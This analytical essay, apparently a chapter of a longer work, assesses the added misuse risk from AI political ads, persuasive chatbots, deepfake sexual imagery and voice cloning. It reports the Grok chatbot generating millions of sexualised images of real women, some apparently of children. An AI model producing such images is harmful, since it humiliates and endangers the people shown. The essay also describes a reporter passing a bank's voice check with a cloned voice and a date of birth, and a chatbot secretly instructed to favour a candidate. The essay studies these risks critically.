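The October figures come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The project had found less than $50,000 in spending for the 2024 cycle. The final total comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which also reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

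Anyone who predicted in 2024 that political deepfakes would stay rare was wrong within two years. But the sceptics' main claim was about effects, and the spending figures offer it some support, because campaigns that could produce video almost free still had to pay to show it to voters. Showing the ads cost an average of over $600,000 per ad in October, while Kapoor and Narayanan had put the cost of making a typical fake without AI at a few hundred dollars at most.

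Many of the ads were not meant to fool anyone. In January Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary, released a video of Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, which Deseret News (2026) described as obviously fabricated. In June a group called Citizens for Sanity ran an ad showing an AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the same seat, wearing a dress and singing a parody of "My Favorite Things". An obvious fake can still mislead people. Tuquero (2026) found in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that AI ads had distorted Talarico's words and positions, and one of them drew millions of views.

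Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported after the election that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Election results alone are weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost heavily, but a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and an ad can win votes for a candidate who still loses. The published counts cover spending and the number of ads, so to find out how many votes the ads moved, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. Until someone does, the sceptics' forecast that better technology would make little difference remains unresolved.

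### Why a conversation is different from a video

The evidence so far concerns material that someone makes once and shows to many people. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier also raised the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative" and left it out of their verdict.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots could change people's political opinions through conversation. Its three experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a short written message from the same model did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, a large study cited in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language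 Models* (2024) found that a single AI-written message moved attitudes by about 6 points on average.

The team also studied what made a chatbot more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% increase turns a shift of 8 points into one of about 12. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. It worked mainly by supplying many factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims from the experiments and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

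Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less, which supports the fifth step of the sceptics' argument. An earlier, much smaller trial had suggested otherwise. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 82% higher than in debates between humans. Without those details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

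Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of typical campaign ads in earlier research. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons are indirect, because the figures for ads come from separate experiments.

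These results are consistent with the sceptics' findings about fake video, because AI saves campaigns much more on conversations than on videos. One video can reach any number of viewers, so AI saves only the one-off cost of making it, which was already low. Each conversation needs its own speaker, which before chatbots meant paying canvassers or finding volunteers, so the cost grew with the audience. AI removes most of that cost. A chatbot can also answer a particular voter's objection, as a good canvasser would.

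The new bottleneck is getting voters to talk to the chatbot. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas most voters would ignore a political chatbot. Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 1% of them have a real conversation with its chatbot, and one conversation in 50 changes a vote. The campaign gains 200 votes. Now suppose a million people already discuss the election with a popular chatbot, and its operator secretly instructs it to favour one candidate. At the same success rate, that changes 20,000 votes. (Both examples are invented.) The distribution argument doesn't apply in the second case, because the operator already has the audience. The threat model also differs, because the wrongdoer would be the company running the chatbot or somebody able to control it.

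Campaigns have begun using AI to talk with voters. In 2024 a few American candidates used chatbot versions of themselves or a synthetic telephone caller, and none of them won, according to the Social Science Research Council. Deseret News reported that by spring 2026 chatbots were giving voters candidates' talking points in private text messages, which are harder for outsiders to monitor than broadcast ads. In experiments, chatbots have persuaded people who engaged with them, but nobody has yet shown how many votes they change in real elections.

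### When people doubt real evidence

If the main damage is to people's trust in genuine evidence, vote counts and engagement figures would leave much of the harm unmeasured. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made this objection before the midterms in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). He thought the main danger was that people would dismiss real material as fake. One person who spoke to NPR (2024) about that year's elections described a "general polluting" of information that led people to stop trying to work out what was true.

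The sceptics are divided on the liar's dividend, the advantage politicians gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan list it among AI's real dangers but exclude it from their study. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that it depends on the technology, and argue that whether such denials work depends mainly on partisanship and how much people already trust the politician. Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, by 2017, before deepfakes were widely known. Experiments by Schiff and colleagues found that crying "fake" helped politicians when a scandal was reported in text but not when voters saw it on video. The video result was reassuring, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was common in campaigns.

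People can also mistake a genuine recording for a deepfake when no one is trying to deceive them. In 2024, a clip of the British MP Rachael Maskell calling for migration to continue spread online. It looked like a deepfake because her lips seemed out of sync with her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. The clip was a genuine recording from a 2015 rally, as the technology news site Verdict reports.

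In a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), researchers added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos and found that viewers became more distrustful of what they saw. Laws that require such labels might therefore deter campaigns from making deepfakes. The finding also suggests that a politician's allies could discredit a genuine recording by falsely labeling it as AI-generated.

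## Image generators and sexual imagery

Most people who made deepfakes were making pornography, while researchers were searching for deepfakes of politicians. In 2022, MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew cited an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them showing women. The usual legal term for such pictures is now *non-consensual intimate images*, meaning nude or sexual images made or shared without the agreement of the person shown. When they show a child, they are *child sexual abuse material*, which is illegal almost everywhere.

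Fake nudes are older than AI, so a common judgment was that image generators added little misuse risk. Anyone with photo-editing software, the reasoning went, could already make such images.

### Who made the comparison

In June 2019 Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* described an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous creator told Vice that the app "doesn't change much" for someone with bad intentions, because people could do the same "very well with Photoshop (after a few hours of tutorial)". He added that someone else would have built it within a year if he had not.

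Vice's test contradicted him. The app took 30 seconds and required no technical knowledge, while a skilled editor needed several minutes and a beginner, according to the creator, first needed hours of training. The app's results were passable for a sharp, well-lit photo of a woman in a bikini and poor for many other photos. But his judgment was wrong even at the time, because there was already evidence that the app removed most of the work.

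He withdrew the app almost at once, but people had already downloaded it more than 500,000 times, according to the newsletter *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI*. By 2020 a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues cite this figure in the 2024 analysis that found considerable added risk from open models. The security company Sensity, which investigated the bot, thought it ran on a version of the withdrawn app. If so, somebody else did build such a thing, as predicted, but they used the creator's own software to do it.

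A skilled editor spending five minutes on each image would have needed about four years of full-time work to make as many images as the bot. This was a clear warning two years before the modern image generators. Photo editing was also no longer the right baseline in 2022, because free AI tools were already making such images, though crudely.

### What OpenAI foresaw

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, makes realistic pictures from written descriptions. In *GLIDE* (December 2021), a paper on an earlier image generator, OpenAI's researchers had warned that people would need far less skill to make believable deepfakes and disinformation if the model were released without safeguards. They released only a small version, trained on data from which they had removed pictures of people, and could not get it to produce recognisable people.

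The team also tested whether combining the small model with another public AI program added risk. Together they produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images, but the quality was roughly the same as when the program was combined with a different public model. Few developers at the time measured added risk this directly. The team warned that people might still misuse the model's ability to edit existing pictures.

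The DALL·E 2 paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), says that better images raised the risk further, partly because they showed fewer signs of being fake. According to the newsletter *DALL·E 2*, a separate risk assessment published by OpenAI covered explicit content, harassment, bullying and exploitation. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that 23 outside researchers tested the model before release and advised OpenAI to start with trusted users only. About 400 people got access at first. OpenAI also filtered sexual content out of the training data, and found that the filter made the model draw fewer women overall.

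Casper and colleagues criticised the assessment for barely mentioning copycats, which is a little unfair, since Vox quotes a passage warning that a demonstration of the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar tools. OpenAI still published many details of its method, and Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues were keen to release because others were catching up.

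Image generators still made a difference by reducing the skill needed to make images. In KQED's *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, a September 2022 interview, OpenAI policy researcher Lama Ahmad listed among DALL·E's benefits that people without Photoshop skills could now make images. Harassers can also make images without those skills, unless something stops them.

OpenAI ran DALL·E 2 on its own computers, blocked explicit requests and the names of famous people, checked the output, and banned users who kept trying. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers later got some sexual content past these filters, but say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale. OpenAI's judgment that it could offer the model safely under these controls therefore held.

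### What Stability AI said

The startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable image generator, with open weights on 22 August 2022, a few days after the leak. An entry in the AI Incident Database, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, dates the first reported sexual fakes to 17 August.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced two protections, a licence that made ethical and legal use "your responsibility" and a filter for unwanted images whose settings users could "readily" adjust. Anyone who downloaded the model could also switch the filter off, and a company cannot enforce a licence against people it cannot see. Kamachee and colleagues add that the training data included a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. Stability AI reported no attempt to test the model for this kind of abuse. If the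 company expected its licence and filter to prevent the abuse, it was wrong from the start.

It is less clear that the company expected little abuse. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, defended open release by telling a columnist in the Taipei Times (2022) that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control these models. This is an argument about who should have power over AI, and someone could accept it while expecting plenty of abuse. The columnist compared Stable Diffusion with photo editing and correctly concluded that Photoshop might fake an embarrassing picture better, but Stable Diffusion was free and took much less skill.

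In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a paper for the US Congress, Stability AI likened its products to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, as tools with which "the user ultimately determines the content". The passage is about creative work and who controls the result. Stability AI did not claim there that the harm would be no greater than before, and in the same paper it praised AI for lowering barriers to entry.

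By November 2022, Stability AI had changed course and removed sexual images from the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, Fortune (2022) reported. Mostaque told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and pornography. But people who preferred the first version already had it, and the company could not take it back.

### Why the comparison failed

Photo editing takes skill that a beginner must learn, and even an expert spends several minutes on each picture. Someone who compares only the best fakes that photo editing and image generators can produce will overlook this skill and time, and may conclude that image generators add no misuse risk.

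More people will make fake nudes if learning how takes less time. To use invented numbers, suppose that in a school of 1,000 pupils, 20 would fake a nude of a classmate if it took one minute, but only one would if it first took five hours of practice. An easy tool would then multiply the attempts by 20, even if its pictures were no better. The figure of 20 in 1,000 may be close to reality. When Thorn, an American child-safety charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, about 2% admitted to having made such an image, and one in 17 said that someone had made one of them.

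The cost per picture determines how many images each person makes and how many people they target. A sexual fake usually targets one particular woman, so its maker needs a new picture for each new victim, whereas one political video can reach a whole electorate.

Sexual fakes also avoid two other obstacles that protected elections, the need to reach many people and the need to fool them. A sexual fake can do its damage in a single class chat, or in a message to the victim herself with a demand for money. It can humiliate her even if everyone knows the picture is fake. Danielle Citron, the law professor who had warned about election deepfakes, told Vice about a victim who felt that her body "wasn't her own anymore". In the simple formula for expected harm, almost every attempt succeeds, so harm rises nearly in proportion to the number of attempts.

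Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, Casper and colleagues emphasized this case, writing, "If Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle." They overstated the difference when they wrote that all earlier methods, including the undressing apps, needed a lot of data, time or skill, since the 2019 app had needed one photograph and half a minute. The new models' advantages over the apps were reliability, realism and the ability to put a person in any scene.

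Even those advantages took a few weeks to appear. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people first used Stable Diffusion mainly to make fakes of celebrities. In September 2022, a new technique let people adapt an image model to one person using a handful of photographs. Volunteers trained versions that specialised in pornography, and others built simple apps around them. A few pictures from social media or a school yearbook were now enough, so almost anyone could become a target. Because this was a composition effect, a tester who had examined only the original model in August would have missed most of the danger to private individuals.

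### What the official counts measure

Two organisations keep the main counts of AI-related child abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives the reports that American technology companies must make by law. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts find abuse images online and get them removed. Their latest full-year figures are for 2025.

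| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | over 1 million |
| Realistic AI videos of child abuse confirmed by the IWF | not given | 13 | 3,440 |

The NCMEC row is close to useless as a measure of AI-made images. It counts reports, and a report can concern an AI-written guide to grooming or an undressing app as well as a picture. NCMEC told Bloomberg that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning data it collected to train AI and reporting matches with known abuse images. Those were mostly old photographs of real abuse, and Amazon said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. The rise in 2025 from 67,000 reports to over a million therefore doesn't measure growth in AI-generated abuse.

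The IWF's count is much cleaner, because an analyst looks at each video and includes it only if it breaks British law. The charity announced an increase of 26,362%, which is so large because the earlier count was only 13. The IWF also searches actively, so its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and for how long. The count leaves out videos that people keep on their own computers, and it will increasingly leave out good fakes that analysts mistake for real footage. Still, more searching can hardly explain a 260-fold rise in 2025, when realistic video generators also became easy to get.

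AI-generated material was still a small part of reported abuse imagery in 2024. The IWF confirmed 245 reports of it that year, up from 51 in 2023, among about 291,000 reports of all kinds. That is less than one in a thousand, although a single report can cover thousands of pictures. In one month of 2023, the IWF found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum, and its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. Thiel and colleagues also found that AI-generated material made up only a small share in their 2023 forum count.

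Small shares matter here because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, AI images may overwhelm the police, who have to work out whether the child in each picture is real and needs rescuing. Some AI images do show real children, because their makers start from photographs of them.

Adults have no equivalent of NCMEC or the IWF, so the evidence about them is indirect. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That figure measures interest, and it may count the same person on several sites. Graphika attributed the growth to open image models, which app makers could use for free. Its analyst Santiago Lakatos told Fortune (2023) that earlier deepfakes had often been blurry, while the new ones looked realistic.

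Kamachee and colleagues think the same thing is now happening with video, and that a few open-weight models are responsible. They counted search results for ten popular families of video models on sites that host sexual and ordinary AI content. On the largest site, one family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the others, so the 94% mostly reflects its popularity. They also use sexual content in general as a stand-in for abuse, which is a guess. The study does support the narrower point that a handful of developers could affect most of this content by filtering their training data.

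### Grok

Until the end of 2025, a person who wanted to harass someone with a fake sexual image generally had to make it in one place and post it in another. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, combined the two steps. In the last days of December, users began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results as public replies, where the women and their followers could see them.

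The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these figures on a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. The estimate for children therefore rests on about 100 images, and sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it did not check which images showed real people who had not consented. The *New York Times* estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Both figures are better read as estimates of sexualised output than as counts of victims.

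Even so, the scale was new. Making 3 million images in that time would have taken nearly 950 skilled photo editors working day and night at five minutes an image.

Governments reacted within days:

- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.
- California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January.
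- The European Commission began proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

On 9 January, X first limited Grok's image feature on its social network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office replied that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change and still got sexualised images, in some cases after telling it that the people pictured had not consented.

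The Grok episode complicates the usual lesson of Stable Diffusion, that open weights caused the trouble. The model behind Grok's images ran on xAI's own computers, as DALL·E 2 had run on OpenAI's. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests and ban users if it chooses to. xAI could also tighten its rules quickly, which Stability AI could not do for a model that people had already downloaded.

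An evaluation of Grok's image quality would also have missed what was new, since other tools could make the same pictures. With Grok, the audience for the pictures included the victim, and users could see strangers making them without being punished.

### Why the debate watched elections

Vice complained in 2019 that politicians and the press were treating deepfakes as a fake news problem, although their most damaging use had always been against women. Three years later, Casper and colleagues suggested that people with political power paid attention to the danger of fake news videos because they were the ones at risk. Victims of sexual fakes had less influence, and police officers had told some of them to "go offline".

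The companies had the same priorities. Ahmad told KQED that OpenAI was trying to combat misinformation and disinformation when it barred users from uploading pictures of people. The rule was also excellent protection against sexual fakes, but she did not give that as the reason.

Evidence of political deepfakes was also easier to find than evidence of sexual ones. Political deepfakes are meant to be public, and journalists compete to expose them. Victims of sexual fakes have good reasons to keep quiet, and researchers who study the images face legal and ethical obstacles, as Kamachee and colleagues found in their own work. A risk assessor who relied on news coverage would have wrongly ranked political deepfakes as the greater danger.

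### What the law has changed

When the undressing app appeared in 2019, the lawyer Carrie Goldberg told Vice that most American state laws against "revenge porn" did not cover it, because the nude body in a fake is not the victim's. California soon let victims of pornographic deepfakes sue. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery at Berkeley, told KQED in 2022 that the law was largely ineffective, since victims had to prove an intent to harm and could do little about a culprit in another country.

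Lawmakers have since closed much of the gap. Britain made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent in January 2024, and to create them in February 2026, a step the government sped up because of Grok. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

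Some evidence suggests that legal pressure can close particular services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of them had shut down or become unavailable in California. The largest website for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025, a few days after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The site blamed a supplier that had withdrawn its service, so the timing may be a coincidence. It is unclear whether these closures reduced the number of victims, because customers can move to another site. Repeating a survey like Thorn's, with the same questions before and after a law takes effect, would be a better test.

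Realistic fake images of child abuse have been illegal in Britain since the 1990s, and AI versions spread anyway, which is a reason to expect only modest results from legislation. A ban on making images works only if the police can find the maker. Noelle Martin, an Australian who found sexual fakes of herself about ten years before she spoke to Fortune (2023), still did not know who had made them. The 48-hour rule avoids this problem because a platform can delete a picture without knowing where it came from. But the rule applies only after a victim complains, so it cannot help a woman who does not know the pictures exist.

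## Voice cloning and fraud

A fraudulent phone call, unlike a fake nude, works only if the person who answers believes it, so people who know that software can copy a voice should be harder to cheat. One of the first companies to offer *voice cloning*, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice, gave this as a reason for releasing the technology to everyone.

In late April 2017 Lyrebird, a Montreal company founded by three doctoral students, announced software that needed only a minute of someone's speech to produce new sentences in the same voice. It demonstrated the software with a fake conversation between Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Lyrebird's ethics statement acknowledged that criminals could use the technology to steal identities and commit fraud. The company said that by releasing it to anyone, "we want to ensure that there will be no such risks", reasoning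 that everyone would soon know voices could be faked.

Lomas (2017), in *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*, quotes Lyrebird co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson, who compared the software's effect to that of Photoshop. De Brébisson also argued that if Lyrebird did not publish the technology, others would, perhaps with bad intentions.

His prediction about competitors was reasonable. Adobe had already demonstrated similar software in November 2016, although it needed 20 minutes of audio, according to The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017). But the prediction supports only the conclusion that holding back would have achieved little. Lyrebird's claim that release would remove the danger also depended on public awareness protecting people from fakes. That claim was wrong when made, because de Brébisson conceded to The Verge that people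 still fell for convincing fake photos even though Photoshop, the company's own comparison, was well known.

The security expert Bruce Schneier responded in *Forging Voice* (Schneier, 2017) on 4 May, about ten days after the launch. He considered fake recordings the obvious use but live imitation the larger risk, with an attacker on the telephone sounding like someone the victim knows. He pointed out that people identify each other by voice all the time, and he did not think they were ready for such imitation.

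In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Lyrebird's cloned voices had a buzz, sounded faintly robotic and lacked breathing sounds. He thought convincing real-time copies were still a few years away. He added that listeners would probably still be able to find out whether someone had tampered with a recording, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check".

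### What the experts expected in 2020

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a workshop on voice cloning on 28 January 2020. By then, researchers could make a near-perfect clone from less than five seconds of speech, according to the FTC's *You Don't Say* (2020). The FTC also noted that two kinds of phone fraud were already common. In a *grandparent scam*, an elderly person gets a call from a supposed grandchild who urgently needs money. In the business version, a supposed boss tells an employee to wire funds to a supplier. Both frauds worked without AI, so they are the baseline for measuring the risk that cloning adds.

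Mona Sedky, a Justice Department lawyer who specialised in online fraud, said many cybercriminals had avoided talking to their victims because conversation leaves traces, takes time and money, and is hard to do well. A foreigner with an accent, for example, may struggle to pass as someone else, VentureBeat reported. Sedky expected criminals to "love this technology". According to MeriTalk, she predicted more grandparent scams and more business email compromise, in which a criminal could now follow up a fake email with a convincing call.

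Of the three bottlenecks Sedky lists, voice cloning clearly helps with sounding like another person. It helps much less with the other two, because a person or another AI must still hold the conversation, and a phone call still leaves records.

The security company Symantec had already reported in September 2019 that it knew of at least three frauds using faked voices. Three cases show that an attack is possible, but they are very little help in predicting how common it will become.

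Several speakers shared Lyrebird's hope that awareness would help. Rupal Patel, who ran a company that makes synthetic voices for people who cannot speak, called awareness one of the biggest safeguards. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, thought that within five years consumers who had heard enough fakes would develop "some kind of immune system". A study from the previous year offered some support. It found that people got better at spotting fake photos when they received feedback.

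But feedback is hard to get. Most people will rarely, if ever, get a call from a cloned relative, and those who are fooled find out after the money has gone. The clones also keep improving, so practice on a 2020 fake may be little help with a later one. Lyu's five years ended in January 2025. In its report on 2025, the FBI judged that synthetic content was becoming increasingly difficult to detect, the opposite of what he had expected.

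### Why knowing about clones is not enough

People encounter cloned voices and doctored photos differently, which the comparison with Photoshop leaves out. Thousands of people see a doctored news photo, and most of them do not have to act on it. If one of them finds the original, the rest can learn that the photo is false. A staged emergency call reaches one frightened person, who has to decide what to do within minutes.

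Someone who knows that voices can be cloned can still reasonably decide to pay a scammer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a caller who sounds like a woman's grandson asks for $5,000 to get out of jail, and she would give $50,000 to spare him a real disaster. If she can only pay or refuse, paying makes sense whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the call is genuine. She could be 85% sure that it is a scam and still send the money. Knowing that clones exist makes her less certain that the caller is her grandson, but that doubt may not be enough to stop her from paying.

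A third choice would protect her. She can hang up and ring her grandson on the number she already has, which takes a minute or two. Scammers try to prevent this by telling her that there is no time, that she must not tell his parents, or that his phone is broken. The FBI's advice, reprinted in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, is to "Take a Beat" and resist the pressure to act quickly. This is more useful than a warning that voices can be faked, because it tells people what to do during the call.

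Cloning also makes recognizing a caller's voice a weaker check on who is calling. A consumer warning in Romance Scams Now's *Cloning Your Relative's Voice For Phone Scams* describes someone who has heard of grandparent scams and stops to think, but is reassured because the caller "sounds just like him". That would have been decent evidence before cloning. The story is only an illustration. A proper test would warn half of a group of volunteers about cloning, teach some of the others to call a relative back to check, and then phone them all months later in a relative's cloned voice.

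A commenter on Schneier's post argued more convincingly than Lyrebird had that people would adapt. When fax machines were new, he wrote, people treated faxes like posted documents and became careful only after one or two frauds against banks. He expected people to learn in the same way to confirm phone requests by other means. This is plausible for companies, which handle payments every day and can make a second check compulsory. It is less plausible for families, who usually have no such procedure and are unlikely to have practised one.

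### A cloned voice and a date of birth

Meanwhile, some banks had automated the habit that worried Schneier. Their phone systems compared a caller's voice with a stored sample and gave the caller access to the account if the two matched. Lloyds Bank in Britain told customers that a voice was "like your fingerprint".

A reporter tested his bank's voice authentication system on his own account in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023). He read about five minutes of European data protection law aloud, uploaded the recording to the AI company ElevenLabs, and got a free clone of his voice. He then rang the bank and played clips of the clone from his laptop, including the required phrase "my voice is my password". The system also asked for his date of birth, which he typed in. This gave him access to his balance and a list of recent payments and transfers.

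The cloned voice and the date of birth gave access to the bank account only when used together, which makes this a composition effect. The bank's voice check was meant to stop a thief who had bought a list of birth dates, and a clone without a birth date would have failed at the first question. Birth dates were easy to find because of earlier data breaches and what people post online.

Information from the account could also help with a second fraud. Someone who calls a customer and recites their last few payments can convincingly pose as a bank employee.

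The test has limits. The reporter had a clean recording of the right person, but a criminal would have to find one. Several other services could not handle his British accent. The bank rejected the ElevenLabs clone several times before he made it read longer passages, which gave it a more natural rhythm. He also did not try to move any money.

The failures are less reassuring than they look because he could keep trying. If a clone passes one time in five and the attempts are independent, someone with ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A bank could remove much of this risk by locking the voice check after two or three failures.

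Lloyds replied that voice identification was optional and still gave "higher levels of security than traditional knowledge-based authentication methods" (checks based on facts such as a password or a mother's maiden name). The bank said the system had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud and that it had not seen anyone use a synthetic voice to defraud its customers.

The bank may well have been right about the average customer in 2023. A criminal can buy stolen answers for millions of people at once, but needs a separate recording for every voice. The reporter himself thought most customers were probably better off with voice identification at the time, though public figures, whose voices are easy to find online, might not be.

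The reply is weaker as a defence of keeping the system, because it compares voice identification with one of the poorest alternatives. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told Vice that organisations should switch to multi-factor authentication, which requires two or more different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from an app. If that was practical, beating security questions was not a strong reason to keep voice identification. The lack of known cases is some evidence in the system's favour, but the system can't distinguish a successful clone from the customer, so some fraud may have gone unnoticed.

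Lloyds' comparison is best scored as undecided. Checking it would require fraud rates for similar customers using each method, before and after cloning became cheap. Even if the comparison was right when Lloyds made it, it would not have stayed right for long, because copying a voice was getting cheaper while the price of a stolen password stayed about the same.

### From a laboratory demonstration to a free website

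The amount of speech that a cloning system needs has fallen from minutes to seconds, though not in a straight line.

| Date | System | Speech used | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Adobe's VoCo | 20 minutes | Demonstration only |
| April 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute | Demonstration, with public release planned |
| January 2020 | Research systems described by the FTC | Under 5 seconds | Mainly researchers |
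| 2023 | ElevenLabs, in the Lloyds test | About 5 minutes | Anyone, free |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's Voice Engine | 15 seconds | A few chosen partners |
| August 2025 | Microsoft's speech service | A few seconds | Customers of the service |

These systems differed in quality, so the table is not a reliable measure of progress. The reporter may also have given ElevenLabs more speech than it needed. The table still shows why the amount of audio a system needs is a poor guide to risk. The research systems of 2020 needed far less audio than the reporter supplied in 2023, but by then a person with no training could make a usable clone on a website for free.

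The main effect of needing less audio was to increase the number of people whose voices could be cloned. Few people outside public life have 20 minutes of clear speech online. Many more have posted a minute of video, and a few seconds might come from a short clip on social media. Once a system needs only a few seconds, reducing the requirement further exposes almost no one new, and fraud is limited by other steps, such as identifying the person's grandparents and collecting the money.

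Language also stopped being a barrier. Microsoft's 2025 model could produce speech in more than 100 languages, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*. This is directly relevant to the accent problem Sedky had described and to the trouble several services had with a British accent two years earlier.

Lyrebird did not keep to its policy of releasing its technology to everyone. The audio-editing company Descript bought it in 2019 and used the technology for a feature that lets podcasters correct their mistakes by typing. The Verge reported that users could clone only their own voices and had to read out randomly generated sentences. This is a sensible barrier because someone who has only an old recording of the victim cannot produce the sentences on demand, although they might be able to with a voice clone from a less careful company.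 Descript's *Ethics Statement* still requires the voice owner's spoken consent.

De Brébisson was right that other companies would offer the technology and that some would take less care. Soon after ElevenLabs launched its service, users of the forum 4chan used it to make celebrities' voices recite racist and transphobic material. The company then asked the public on Twitter which safeguards it should add. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined products from six companies and found that four did not take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning.

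### OpenAI keeps Voice Engine back

OpenAI, by contrast, withheld voice cloning from most users. It developed a cloning model called Voice Engine in late 2022 and, from September 2023, used it to give ChatGPT a set of voices based on recordings by professional actors. Users could choose among these voices but could not add their own. On 29 March 2024, two months after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that the model could copy any voice from 15 seconds of speech and that the company would not release it widely for now.

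A small group of partners had tested OpenAI's voice-cloning tool for uses such as translating videos and restoring the speech of a young patient with a brain tumour. They had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also watermarked the audio with a hidden signal that identified it as OpenAI's. For any wider release, it recommended verifying speakers' consent and blocking voices too similar to those of prominent people.

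Like Lyrebird, OpenAI wanted the public to know what the technology could do, but it published samples without releasing the tool to everyone. This shows that a company can raise awareness without giving everybody access. OpenAI also urged institutions to phase out voice checks for bank accounts, a change that does not depend on each customer staying alert during a phone call.

It is unclear how much fraud the decision prevented. Voice Engine would have considerably expanded what a fraudster could do in a world without voice cloning, but services such as ElevenLabs had been available for over a year, so it probably added little. Still, OpenAI withheld only the cloning and kept offering text-to-speech, which is enough for most people who want a computer to read aloud, since they do not need it to sound like a particular person.

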